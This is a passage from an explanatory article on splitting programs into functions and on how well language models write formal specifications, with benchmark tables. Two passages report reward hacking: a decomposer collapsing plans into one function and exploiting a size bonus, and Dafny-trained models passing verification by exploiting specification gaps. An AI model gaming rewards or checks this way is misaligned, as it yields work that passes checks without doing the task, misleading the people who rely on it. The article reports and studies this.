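The number β controls how much a rare success counts. When β is very large, the score is close to the average reward, and when β is near zero, it is close to the best single reward. For the small Alibaba model Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers chose β = 0.07. With this value, a set of 512 results scores 0.56 if only one is a success and 0.95 if half are. The average rewards would be 0.002 and 0.5.

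This suits a search for hard-to-find solutions. However, it gives the decomposer little incentive to write specifications that implementers follow reliably, because a plan that works once in 512 tries already earns more than half of the maximum score.

### Results on contest problems

Decugis and colleagues compared DecompRL with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes whole programs. They also tried training methods that encourage varied answers. The table shows the share of 279 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark that Qwen 2.5 7B solved with a given number of generated tokens per problem.

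| Tokens per problem | No extra training | GRPO | Best method for varied answers | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

DecompRL does badly on small token budgets because one plan with all its versions takes about 4,000 tokens, while a whole program from GRPO takes about 550. It moves ahead at around 50,000 tokens. At 500,000 tokens, it solves about eleven more problems than GRPO and about six more than the best of the other methods.

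The systems tested very different numbers of programs to reach these scores. With 500,000 tokens, GRPO can write about 900 programs, while DecompRL can write about 125 plans and test up to 4,096 combinations of each, for a total of up to about half a million programs. A problem also counts as solved if any program passes the hidden tests, so 0.48 is the share of problems for which at least one program was correct. To return that program to a user, a system would need tests good enough to identify it.

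To produce 512 candidate programs for one problem, DecompRL generates about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000. But running the candidates to test them takes most of the time either way, so without parallel work the total falls only from about 14,000 seconds to 11,900. Spreading the work over many machines gave speedups of 1.3 to 3.6 times.

Splitting without special training made results worse. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 14% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it wrote whole programs with about 4,000 tokens, 11% when the researchers only prompted it to split them, and 18% after DecompRL training. With the same number of tokens, prompting Llama 3.1 8B to split programs lowered its score from 26.6% to 14.5% on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. Decugis and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to the models' unfamiliarity with splitting programs. Only 65% of the sample solutions in the CodeContests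 training set contain any functions, and chat models have had much practice writing complete answers. Incomplete specifications could also lower the scores, and the experiments do not separate the two causes. Even after DecompRL training, Qwen did worse on easy problems than the original model did when it wrote whole programs.

These models are small and far weaker than the best of December 2026, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what current models can do. A stronger model would write whole programs more reliably, which would reduce the need for recombination, but it might also write better plans.

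### What training does to the specifications

During training, the decomposer wrote plans with fewer and fewer functions. At the extreme, it would put everything into one function, making DecompRL ordinary whole-program generation. Decugis and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raises its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. When they added a reward bonus for larger plans, the model exploited the bonus instead.

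The drift toward fewer functions also makes sense because writing specifications takes work. A plan with two functions leaves less to specify than a plan with six, and a model implementing a larger piece can settle more of the details itself. Avoiding unnecessary boundaries is reasonable if the aim is only a working program, but it gives up the combinations that DecompRL relies on. In the Llama experiments, the models that wrote larger plans improved faster as the researchers allowed more attempts.

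Training can also make specifications both less accurate and more useful. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small models that process lists. For instance, to turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], a program can subtract 2 from every number, keep the positive results and double them. One model, the decomposer, specifies the first step by predicting its output, [7, -1, 2, -2, -1], and a second model, the solver, writes code for that step. A decomposer that had only learned to imitate reference steps predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, -1]. Three of the five numbers are right, but the input's two 1s became 0 and -1, which no operation that treats each number separately could produce.

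The researchers then gave the decomposer an added reward when its predictions made the right code easier for the solver to find. On the Deepcoder test set, its predictions matched the reference steps only 31.7% of the time, down from 79.2%, but the decomposer and solver together solved 73.6% of the tasks, up from 66.5%. A wrong specification can still be a useful hint because the system never checks whether a step's code produces the specified output.

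A hint of this kind is tuned to one solver, and Zenkner and colleagues note that the decomposer needs retraining whenever the solver changes. The same solver did much better with correct specifications, completing 94.7% of the tasks when given the reference steps. When the researchers trained the decomposer on rewards alone, with no reference steps to imitate, its predictions became nearly meaningless and the two models together solved fewer than 20% of the tasks.

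### How tests rescue a poor specification

Whole-program tests do not check whether a function follows its specification. Any combination that works is kept, even if an implementer ignored the specification or happened to guess what it left out.

Zelikman and colleagues give an example in which the comments on two functions are swapped. The task was to compute the next state of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, and then flip every cell. Parsel had the model split the task into two helper functions. In the finished program, the comment above `invert_array` describes the rules of the game, and the comment above `game_of_life_iteration` describes flipping the cells. The code in each function matches its name, and the program passes its tests. If both implementers had followed the comments, the program would have flipped the cells before applying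 the rules, and it would have failed.

In a similar example from DecompRL, the problem asks for the smallest number that is at least n and has only ones in binary, so the answer for 5 is 7. The trained decomposer produced six signatures with no docstrings. One was for a function called `main`, which it described outside the plan as a placeholder. By its explanation, `next_power_of_two` rounds n up to a power of two and leaves n unchanged if it already is one. The last function then subtracts one. For n = 4, that gives 3, which is too small. Decugis and colleagues report that the plan still led to correct programs. The implementers probably worked out the answer from the problem statement, which they could all see.

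With enough versions of each function, some will almost certainly work together by chance, even if the specification is vague. Take the search function whose specification permits returning either -1 or the length of the list. If eight implementers write the function, eight write its caller, and each picks one of the two conventions at random, the chance that no pair matches is about one in 33,000. A good test will find a matching pair. With only one implementer on each side, the conventions would differ half the time.

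A faulty plan can also pass its tests. Parsel's program for the airports passes all three tests for the complete task, but it gives the wrong answer when a road between two cities costs 3 and an airport in each city costs 2. The cheapest solution is the road. The program instead builds two airports for 4, because the plan is to find the cheapest way to connect both cities and the sky, and the task doesn't require a connection to the sky. Each function does what its description requires, so writing more versions would not help. Only another test or a better plan would expose the error.

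### What remains without such tests

Contest problems suit recombination unusually well. In the DecompRL training set, a problem has about ten tests on average, and each runs in under a tenth of a second. If a program's tests took ten minutes, trying 4,096 combinations would take 28 days of computing time. Correct combinations are also rarer in larger programs. If a program has 100 functions and each version has a 90% chance of being correct, only about one combination in 38,000 is entirely correct.

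Testing each function separately would reduce the search to 800 versions, eight per function. But someone has to write those tests, which are also specifications. A decomposer that leaves a requirement out of a function's description may leave it out of the tests too.

Models can write the tests, as GPT-4 did for Parsel, but they make mistakes in tests too. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, found that when GPT-3.5 wrote both a program and a test that it failed, the test was often wrong. Their system, FunCoder, collects eleven versions of a function, runs them all on inputs that a model has suggested, and keeps the version whose results agree most with those of the others, so it doesn't need expected results. This resembles the voting in MAKER, except that FunCoder compares what the code does instead of how it is written.

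FunCoder also relaxes the independence assumption. After building the functions at the bottom of the plan, it rewrites their callers using the finished versions. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 solved 72.6% of the problems with splitting alone and 78.7% with this rewriting, though some of the gain may come from having a second try. Choosing by agreement raised the figure to 85.4%, compared with 80.5% when choosing with model-written tests.

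So a good part of the method still works without reliable tests, at least on short and clearly worded problems. But agreement indicates the most common reading of a specification, which may not be the intended one, as with the request to remove duplicates.

Weak tests carry a further danger when the search is large. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, shows that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes an imperfect checker, the likelier it is that the answer is wrong. Suppose right programs always pass and a fraction ε of the wrong ones pass too. If a fraction α of all candidates is right, the share of passing programs that are wrong is

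```
(1-α) × ε / (α + (1-α) × ε)
```

If tests accept one in every thousand wrong programs, about 0.1% of the programs that pass are wrong when half the candidates are correct, but about 91% are wrong when only one candidate in 10,000 is correct. Recombination is meant for hard problems, where correct programs are this rare, so it needs much stricter tests than an easy problem would.

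## How often do models specify a single, clearly described function correctly?

A system that can't filter finished programs with strict tests depends on the decomposer to write good contracts. The easiest way to measure that skill is to give a model one function and a complete, clear description of it. The model only has to turn that description into a precise precondition and postcondition, without deciding what the function is for or fitting it to other pieces. When researchers tested leading models this way in May 2026, the best one succeeded on 78% of the problems and the second best on 58%.

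### Specifying 581 contest problems

Those figures come from Verus-SpecGym, the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues illustrate with the leftmost-position search. Its 581 problems are from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and most are much harder than that example. Each problem states exactly which inputs can occur and which results count as right, because an automatic judge has to mark every answer.

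The model works as an agent, so it can read files, run commands and revise its draft. It receives the problem statement, a file with the input and result types already filled in, documentation for Verus, a finished example for another problem, and three sample tests. It can check its draft against the samples any number of times. Each attempt may cost up to $2.50, last up to 75 minutes and use up to 400 calls to the model.

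After the model submits its specification, the benchmark runs four kinds of hidden tests. For an average problem, the specification must accept 80 valid inputs and 78 correct results, and reject 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong results. It fails if it gets any of these wrong.

Ordinary test collections contain only valid inputs with right results, so a specification that accepts everything would pass them all. This benchmark also includes invalid inputs and wrong results, which Agarwal and colleagues took from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants submit to break each other's programs. If the website rejects a hack as invalid, it becomes an invalid input in the benchmark. If the hack is valid and the attacked program gives a wrong answer, that answer is included as a wrong result. Contestants design hacks to exploit real mistakes, so these cases tend to involve details that are easy to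 overlook.

The table shows the share of problems on which each model's specification passed. The last column counts only the valid inputs and right results.

| Model | All tests | Only cases it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

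If the tests left out invalid inputs and wrong results, GPT-5.3-Codex would look almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On about 109 problems, its specification accepted everything it should but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong result.

Some specifications fail because they do not compile, so the benchmark cannot test them. This happened on 54 (22%) of the 245 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex failed. The three open models, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, made syntax errors far more often, and these errors caused most of their failures on several kinds of test. Their low scores therefore reflect difficulty with Verus syntax as well as difficulty with specifications.

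Failures were more common on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90% of the easiest problems and 50% of the hardest, though the hardest group was small. The 10% failure rate on the easiest problems matters more for splitting software into small pieces, because most functions in an ordinary program don't need a clever algorithm.

Chance also plays a large part. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the whole benchmark, and it passed between 56% and 58% of the problems each time. But it passed only 34.8% in all three runs, and 75.6% in at least one. These two figures would be equal if the same problems failed every time, and about 18% and 92% if every problem had the same chance of passing in each run. The actual figures lie between these extremes, so repeated attempts help when there are tests, like the benchmark's hidden ones, to pick out the right specification.

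### Three recurring errors

Agarwal and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the failed specifications: omitting conditions on the input, accepting wrong results and rejecting right ones.

In one problem, the input is n rectangles, at least n - 1 of which are guaranteed to share a common point, and the program must find such a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both wrote preconditions that checked the number of rectangles and the range of their coordinates but left out this guarantee. A hack exposed the omission with three rectangles stacked vertically with gaps between them. No point lies in two of them, so no program could return a right answer, yet the preconditions accept the input. An implementer with a verifier could not write code that passes, much like the builder of the search function who was never told that the list was sorted.

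Another problem asks for all the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition checked only that no pair contained two even numbers. Every correct answer passes this check, but so do many wrong ones, because it accepts pairs such as 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

A similar mistake occurred on a problem that asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a formula to compare two rectangles by this value but never used it, so its postcondition accepts any rectangle that the sticks can form. Kimi K2.6's postcondition requires only that the answer contain two pairs of equal numbers. For sticks of lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, it accepts the answer 12, 12, 1, 1, although no stick has length 12.

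Writing too much can produce a specification that rejects correct results. One problem asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie inside at least one of several circles, all centred on a horizontal line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's postcondition computed the answer by cutting the circles into horizontal strips, sorting the strips, merging those that overlapped and adding up their lengths. This computation contained a mistake, so the postcondition rejected the correct answer of 13 for a circle of radius 2 with a smaller circle inside it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the same problem with a simpler method that finds the tallest circle at each horizontal position and counts the points up to its edge.

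Gemini's postcondition was in effect a second program that could contain its own bugs. A specification is most useful when it describes what a correct answer looks like without computing one. That isn't always possible, because a specification for a task such as counting has to define the count.

### Solving a problem without being able to specify it

A model might write a bad specification because it doesn't understand the problem. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex could solve in Python the problems it had specified wrongly. They left out problems with several right answers, because the tests might have rejected a program that returned a correct answer other than the expected one. Of the remaining 187 problems with results for both tasks, the model solved 153 (82%).

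So in most of these cases, the model understood the problem well enough to write a working program. The comparison has two limits. It starts from failed specifications, so it doesn't show how often the model could specify a problem it couldn't solve. It also compares Python, which models handle very well, with Verus, which appears far less in their training data.

The pairing problem suggests another reason why code can be easier than a contract. Neighbouring whole numbers never share a divisor greater than 1, so a program can simply pair 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and so on, without computing a single divisor. The specification can't use this shortcut. It has to accept every right pairing that any implementer might produce and reject every wrong one, so it needs the general rule. (This problem has many right answers, so it was not among the 187.)

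GPT-5.3-Codex also did not reliably judge its own specifications. Agarwal and colleagues showed it the problem statement, a few tests and one of its specifications, and asked whether the specification was correct. It approved 49 of the 191 specifications that compiled but were wrong, and 310 of the 336 that had passed every test. The check is still useful, because 36% of the specifications that compiled were wrong, compared with 14% of those the model approved.

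### Why other studies report such different rates

Other studies of the same skill give figures from below 1% to 90%. Most of the variation comes from what they count as success.

*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) tests models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests and explicit preconditions. In the task, called NL2Contract, the model sees a function's signature and comment and must write a contract in Python in a single reply. The researchers then apply two checks.

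The first uses CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its contract. CrossHair checks each contract against a correct program for up to 60 seconds. The contract passes if CrossHair finds no invalid input that the precondition accepts and no correct result that the postcondition rejects. Contracts from GPT-5 (Chat), an OpenAI model from 2025, passed 81.1% of the time with one attempt and 90.0% with the best of ten. This check is lenient because a contract whose postcondition accepts every result would still pass if its precondition were sound.

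The second check tests whether CrossHair can use the contract to expose every one of a set of faulty programs, typically 55 per problem. Only 29.9% of GPT-5's contracts passed both checks. The drop is partly because CrossHair sometimes fails to find an input that would reveal the fault. When the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger the faults, the share rose only to 39.5%, even though the problems are easy by Codeforces standards.

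Richter and Wehrheim also show that results depend heavily on the prompt. With an earlier prompt that asked only for a postcondition, 13.0% of GPT-5's specifications passed the first check, compared with 81.1% when the prompt asked for a full contract. Most of the failures were due to missing preconditions. In one example, a function returns the largest prime factor of n, and its comment says that n is greater than 1 and not prime. The model's postcondition required the result to be a prime factor of n but put no condition on n, so CrossHair reported a bug in a correct program for n = 1. The postcondition was also too weak, because it did not require the largest factor and would accept 3 for n = 15. A decomposer should therefore ask for preconditions explicitly, which only requires a change to the prompt.

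Models scored much lower on the same problems under stricter checks in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Six models wrote specifications in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, given both the description and a working program. To pass, a specification needed a proof that it accepts the right result for every test input, with about 756 inputs per problem. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which also wrote the proofs, passed on 28.05% of the problems, GPT-5 on 15.24% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 14.63%.

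These pass rates are a limited measure of specification quality because they also depend on whether Gemini 3 Pro Preview can complete the proofs. When Yang and colleagues put their own carefully reviewed specifications through the same process, only 30.49% (50 problems) passed, because Gemini could not complete all the proofs. Gemini's own specifications passed on 46 problems, or 28%. The small gap may mean that Gemini's specifications were nearly as good as the experts', or only that both sets passed on the same easy problems.

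Yang and colleagues describe this difficulty as a duality. A proof may fail because of the specification or the prover, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which. Syntax problems were easier to diagnose, and only 78% of Gemini's specifications, 67% of GPT-5's and 60% of Claude's compiled. The researchers conclude that for simple problems, models mostly understood the intended behavior but had trouble expressing it in Rocq.

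The lowest figure comes from CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 problems in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. A model must write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden expert-written one, write a program, and prove that the program meets the specification. According to Yang and colleagues, the success rate was 0.621%, or one problem. They object that such a result can't separate good models from bad ones or show which step failed. They also question CLEVER's rule that its expert specifications must not contain executable code. About 40% of their own specifications used recursive functions, which are executable, and avoiding them made the specifications longer and the proofs harder.

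Problem difficulty can't explain these differences, because the hardest problems, from Codeforces, produced some of the highest scores. The number of attempts explains a little more. Richter and Wehrheim's models had one reply and no feedback, while a single attempt in Verus-SpecGym could include 75 minutes of checking and revising. The strictness of the evaluation matters most. Running a specification on a few hundred cases takes little compute and gives a clear result, whereas requiring proofs lets the prover's weaknesses lower the score.

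*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies several standards to the same 7,081 contracts, which were written by older models such as GPT-4o and accepted by Verus together with the accompanying code. When tested on sample inputs and results, 67% of the contracts passed every case. The researchers also tried to prove each contract equivalent to a reference and succeeded for 47%. The true share of faithful contracts could be higher than 47%, because a failed proof doesn't establish a difference.

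The same study altered contracts in known ways to see which errors its tests would miss. The tests caught 391 of 394 preconditions made too strong and 334 of 415 postconditions made too weak, but none of the 72 postconditions made too strong. Every correct result in the tests came from one reference program, so the tests could not show when a contract wrongly rejected a different correct result. Verus-SpecGym is less exposed to this problem because the hacks add correct answers from many contestants' programs.

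### Newer models

The most recent large comparison, *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026), tested models on 300 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The models had to write both specifications and programs in Lean. A specification passed if it compiled, gave the right verdict on every test case and satisfied several language models acting as judges.

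| Model | Specification, first try | Specification, best of four | Program, first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 81.3% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 76.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 29.8% | 59.7% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.2% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 39.3% | 54.8% |

Claude Opus 5 wrote a correct program on the first try 93% of the time but an acceptable specification only 58% of the time. Both were in Lean, so unfamiliarity with the language can't explain the whole gap, as it might have with Python and Verus. Part of the gap comes from the rules for specifications. The judges reject a postcondition that restates an algorithm, even if it accepts exactly the right results, and the model also had to supply a second version that Lean can run on test cases.

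Specifying a function isn't always harder for models than programming it. On Verina, a set of 189 problems with specifications written by experts, Claude Opus 5 wrote a correct specification on 77.8% of first tries and a correct program on only 57.0%. Verina checks whether a specification agrees with the expert's on test cases, without judges. Which task is harder therefore depends on the problems and the required format.

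Examples in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 42.1% of the Verina problems when the prompt contained only the description and 85.1% when it also contained test cases. Claude Opus 5 rose from 77.8% to 86.2%. With test cases and four tries, GPT-5.6-Sol found a correct specification for 97.9% of the problems. A decomposer could likewise work out a few examples before it writes the contract, though it would have to get them right without help.

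Training made an even larger difference. Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained two small Alibaba models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, first on examples of good specifications and then with reinforcement learning. A specification received the full reward if it passed every check and a smaller one if it failed partway. On the LeetCode problems, the smaller model's first-try score rose from 0.2% to 58.6%, and the larger one's rose from 4.5% to 65.7%, above Claude Opus 5's score. On Verina with examples, the larger model reached 91.9%. The general models may therefore score poorly more because they lack practice than because of a fundamental obstacle.

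These rates are slightly too high. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed every check and found mistakes in ten, all in the preconditions. Preconditions also caused most of the problems in Richter and Wehrheim's study, and two of the strongest models got them wrong on the rectangle problem. Test collections tend to have fewer invalid inputs than valid ones, so they are less likely to catch a missing condition on the input.

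How the researchers built their benchmark suggests what models can do with every available aid. They had Kimi K3 write specifications and programs for 3,109 LeetCode problems, with other models planning and judging. About a third passed all the checks at the first attempt, and 97.7% passed with up to 18 rounds of repair. One of the researchers then read the 300 test problems by hand and found an error in some part of 21 of them. Later proof attempts turned up one more, so about 7% of the test problems still had an error after tests, judging and repairs.

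Kimi K3 had help that a decomposer normally lacks, because a decomposer writes the contract before any solution exists. LeetCode supplied a working solution for every problem, which the researchers could use to compute the correct test results.

Models score lower when the problem statement is less tidy than a contest problem's. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tests how well coding agents turn 291 single prose requirements into programs that check whether code meets them. GLM-5.3 scored 62.9% for faithfulness, GPT-5.6-Sol 61.9%, and Claude Opus 5 50.2%. The agents' checks also raised false alarms at rates of 15% to 27%. When work is split into pieces, a false alarm would send a correct piece back to its implementer for repair.

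### Proofs have improved faster

Models have made quicker progress when they are given the specification. *DafnyBench* (2024) is a collection of Dafny programs with their contracts, and the model must add the hints the verifier needs to complete each proof. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that the best score rose from about 68% to about 89%. The later figure comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which a version of Claude Opus completed 89.2% of the 782 programs. Together, the models tested completed 96.8%.

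Adding hints to a program known to be correct is a fairly easy proof task. In the same study, the best model, GPT-5, succeeded on only 38.0% of 4,006 Lean tasks that required it to write both the program and the proof. But by November 2026, systems built on language models had proved all 300 reference programs in the AuXSpec benchmark correct, with proofs of about 160 lines each, though only after people had corrected the faulty specifications.

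Feedback probably explains the difference. A verifier accepts or rejects every proof, so even if most attempts fail, a model can keep trying until one passes, and developers can train on the successes. A specification has no comparable check unless somebody has collected cases that it should accept and reject. Where such cases exist, as for the AuXSpec models, specification writing improved quickly too.

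Weak specifications also become more dangerous as models get better at proving. Tan used reinforcement learning to train models on Dafny tasks, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted their program. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from models that exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the tasks with such gaps, further training raised the success rate only from 9.7% to 31.1%. If a contract is missing a clause, an implementer trained this way could write a program that passes verification but does nothing useful.

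## Can models specify functions inside a real code base?

Unlike a contest problem, a helper function in a large program seldom comes with a full statement of what it must do. Its purpose may be spread across a one-line comment, the surrounding code, and how its callers use the result. A decomposer that splits a job inside an existing project has to work from such clues, and models do much worse with them than with contest problems.

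### Contracts for 500 bug reports and feature requests

CodeSpecBench (Chen et al., April 2026) measures both skills with the same kind of contract, a pair of executable Python checks. A contract passes only if it accepts every valid case and rejects every invalid one.

The function-level tasks are 2,494 LeetCode problems with about 218 test cases each. The repository-level tasks are 500 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the plotting library matplotlib. The model receives the report, the relevant code and the signatures of the functions that developers later changed, and writes contracts for those functions. The benchmark then runs the project's tests with the contracts attached. The contracts must accept every test run on the repaired project and reject the runs that trigger the bug on the old version.

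| Model | LeetCode problems | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 47.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 2.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 28.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.3% | 6.8% |

Every model in the table lost at least half of its score, and several lost more than 90%. The all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy on individual cases fell too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's contracts correctly classified about 95% of individual cases on LeetCode problems, but only 58% of valid cases and 54% of invalid ones on repository tasks.

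The kind of mistake also changed. On LeetCode, contracts were mostly too weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's contracts accepted all the valid cases for 88% of the problems but rejected all the invalid ones for only 53%. On repository tasks, its contracts again rejected all the invalid cases for 53% of the tasks, but they accepted all the valid ones for only 31%, so they often rejected correct behavior.

Chen and colleagues trace much of this to the difficulty of fitting a contract into a project. In a third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, the contract used a name that it had not imported or that did not exist. Such a contract crashes when it runs, so it rejects correct and faulty behavior alike. In roughly another third, the contract was too strict or relied on details that callers should not depend on. One contract allowed a function to return only three types of result, although an ordinary decimal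 number was also correct. Another required an internal setting in a plotting object, which would rule out other implementations that draw the same picture. The remaining failures were mostly mismatched signatures, broken test set-ups and contracts that never ran.

The 20.2% therefore partly measures how well a model can attach a contract to unfamiliar test machinery. An agent that could run its draft and read the error messages would probably fix many of these faults. But in a related analysis, 82% of Claude's contracts could run inside the project and only 21% passed, so many contracts had other mistakes.

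One contract that Chen and colleagues print covers the case in its bug report and little else. SymPy, an algebra library, raised an error when a user asked for the solutions of n cos(n) = 3 sin(n). It should have returned a set defined by that equation. The model's postcondition checks for this exact equation and requires the right set. For any other equation, it requires only that the result, if there is one, be a set. The contract would accept the same error for n cos(n) = 4 sin(n), so it is really a test written as a contract. The benchmark has only about three bug-triggering tests per task, so it may not distinguish such a contract from a more general one.

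The same models can repair far more of these bugs than they can specify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 77.2% of the 500 issues and GPT-5 resolved 72.8%. However, the models' developers reported these figures themselves, and they usually let a model explore the project and run code when they measure repairs.

### Short functions and their dependencies

To study which functions are hard to specify, Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, asked five models to write postconditions for 420 functions from 121 Python and Java projects. They counted a set of postconditions as complete if it accepted the original function in every test and rejected about 24 deliberately broken versions. On average, GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 21% of the time.

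In a typical incomplete answer, Claude specified a function that computes the distance between two points. The postconditions required the result to be a non-negative decimal number that is zero only when the points are the same. For the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the distance is 5, but they would also accept 6. In a sample of 50 gaps like this, 78% involved the returned value, and many of those values were single numbers or pieces of text.

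Functions that used other parts of their project were harder to specify than functions that needed only the language's standard tools. Averaged over the models, the share of complete answers in Java was 19% for the first group and 32% for the second. In Python, it was 4% and 9%. Scores also fell steadily as functions got longer, and were about twice as high for functions under 20 lines as for functions of 40 lines or more.

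These two findings have opposite implications for fine-grained decomposition, because splitting a long function makes each piece shorter but also makes the pieces depend on one another. Short functions may have scored well because they did simpler jobs, in which case splitting a difficult function would help less than one would expect from the figures.

### Contracts and proof hints

Other studies judge a contract by whether a verifier can prove that the code meets it, so their scores also depend on the hints the proof needs. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) gives the example of a Java function that starts with a number, num, and adds 2 to it t times. The contract requires the result to equal num + 2t. To prove this for every t, the verifier also needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that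 the total is num + 2(i - 1) at the start of pass i. Without it, the proof can fail even though the contract and the code are both right.

Their benchmark, FormalBench, contains 700 short Java programs that the researchers had checked by hand. A model reads a program and adds the contract and hints. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 11.2% of the programs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10.5%. The best result with more elaborate prompts was 16.6%, from DeepSeek-V3, and success stayed below 10% for programs with loops. When the researchers rewrote programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables, models failed on 27% to 39% of the cases where they had succeeded before. These models are from 2025 or earlier.

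C programs need even more hints, because a verifier must also track which parts of memory each function may use. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 303 C functions with VeriFast, a verifier that does this. One of the paper's examples, a function that adds an item to the end of a list, has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of definitions and hints.

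Each model received three versions of every function, one with a prose description, one with a formal contract, and one with a fuller contract that included details such as memory allocation. The models produced 2,727 outputs, and 31.4% of them passed verification.

| Share verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a prose description | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
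| From a formal contract | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| From a fuller contract | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% | 39.9% |
| Concurrent code, all versions | 10.4% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Code with loops, all versions | 9.4% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 11.4% |

Even when the models started from a fuller contract, most outputs failed, so bad contracts can't be the main cause of failure. The researchers repaired 354 failed outputs by hand and found 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logic errors, and 23% were mistakes in syntax or types. In the other 71%, the model had left out something the verifier needed, often a hint about memory.

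A better measure of specification skill is how closely the contracts that models wrote from prose match the intended ones. The researchers judged 71% equivalent, 11% stronger, 13% weaker and the rest different in some other way. Models wrote an equivalent contract almost three times as often as they produced code that verified. The 71% is a rough figure, though, because the reviewers often disagreed about what the prose meant.

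Verification doesn't show that a contract matches anyone's intention, either. In Fan and colleagues' example, the contract for a function that adds an item to a list requires only that the input and output lists not loop back on themselves. A function that returned the old list without adding the item would also pass verification. *Path2Spec* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an earlier tool, SpecGen, running on GPT-3.5, got a program through verification with an empty specification.

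### When the code is wrong

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) warns that a model that derives a specification from existing code may copy the code's bugs. Suppose a search function returns the last position of a value k, but its callers need the first. The model could write a postcondition that requires the last position. The function would then pass verification despite the bug.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this danger in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026). They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems, 500 correct and 903 wrong. Three models received the problem statement and a program, without being told whether it worked, and wrote a specification with the hints needed to verify the program. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

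On the correct programs, adding the problem statement lowered the success rate. GPT-5.5's specifications verified 36.6% of the time when it saw only the code and 25.2% when it also saw the statement. One problem describes a diamond of cells that grows in steps and asks how many cells it has after n steps. The program returns 2n(n-1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was trivial. With the statement, it defined the count step by step, and the verifier could not prove that this count equals the formula. The second specification is more useful despite failing, because the first would have verified even if the formula had been wrong.

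The next table compares how often correct and wrong programs passed verification when the models saw both the statement and the code. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that half of all programs are wrong.

| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Share of verified programs that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
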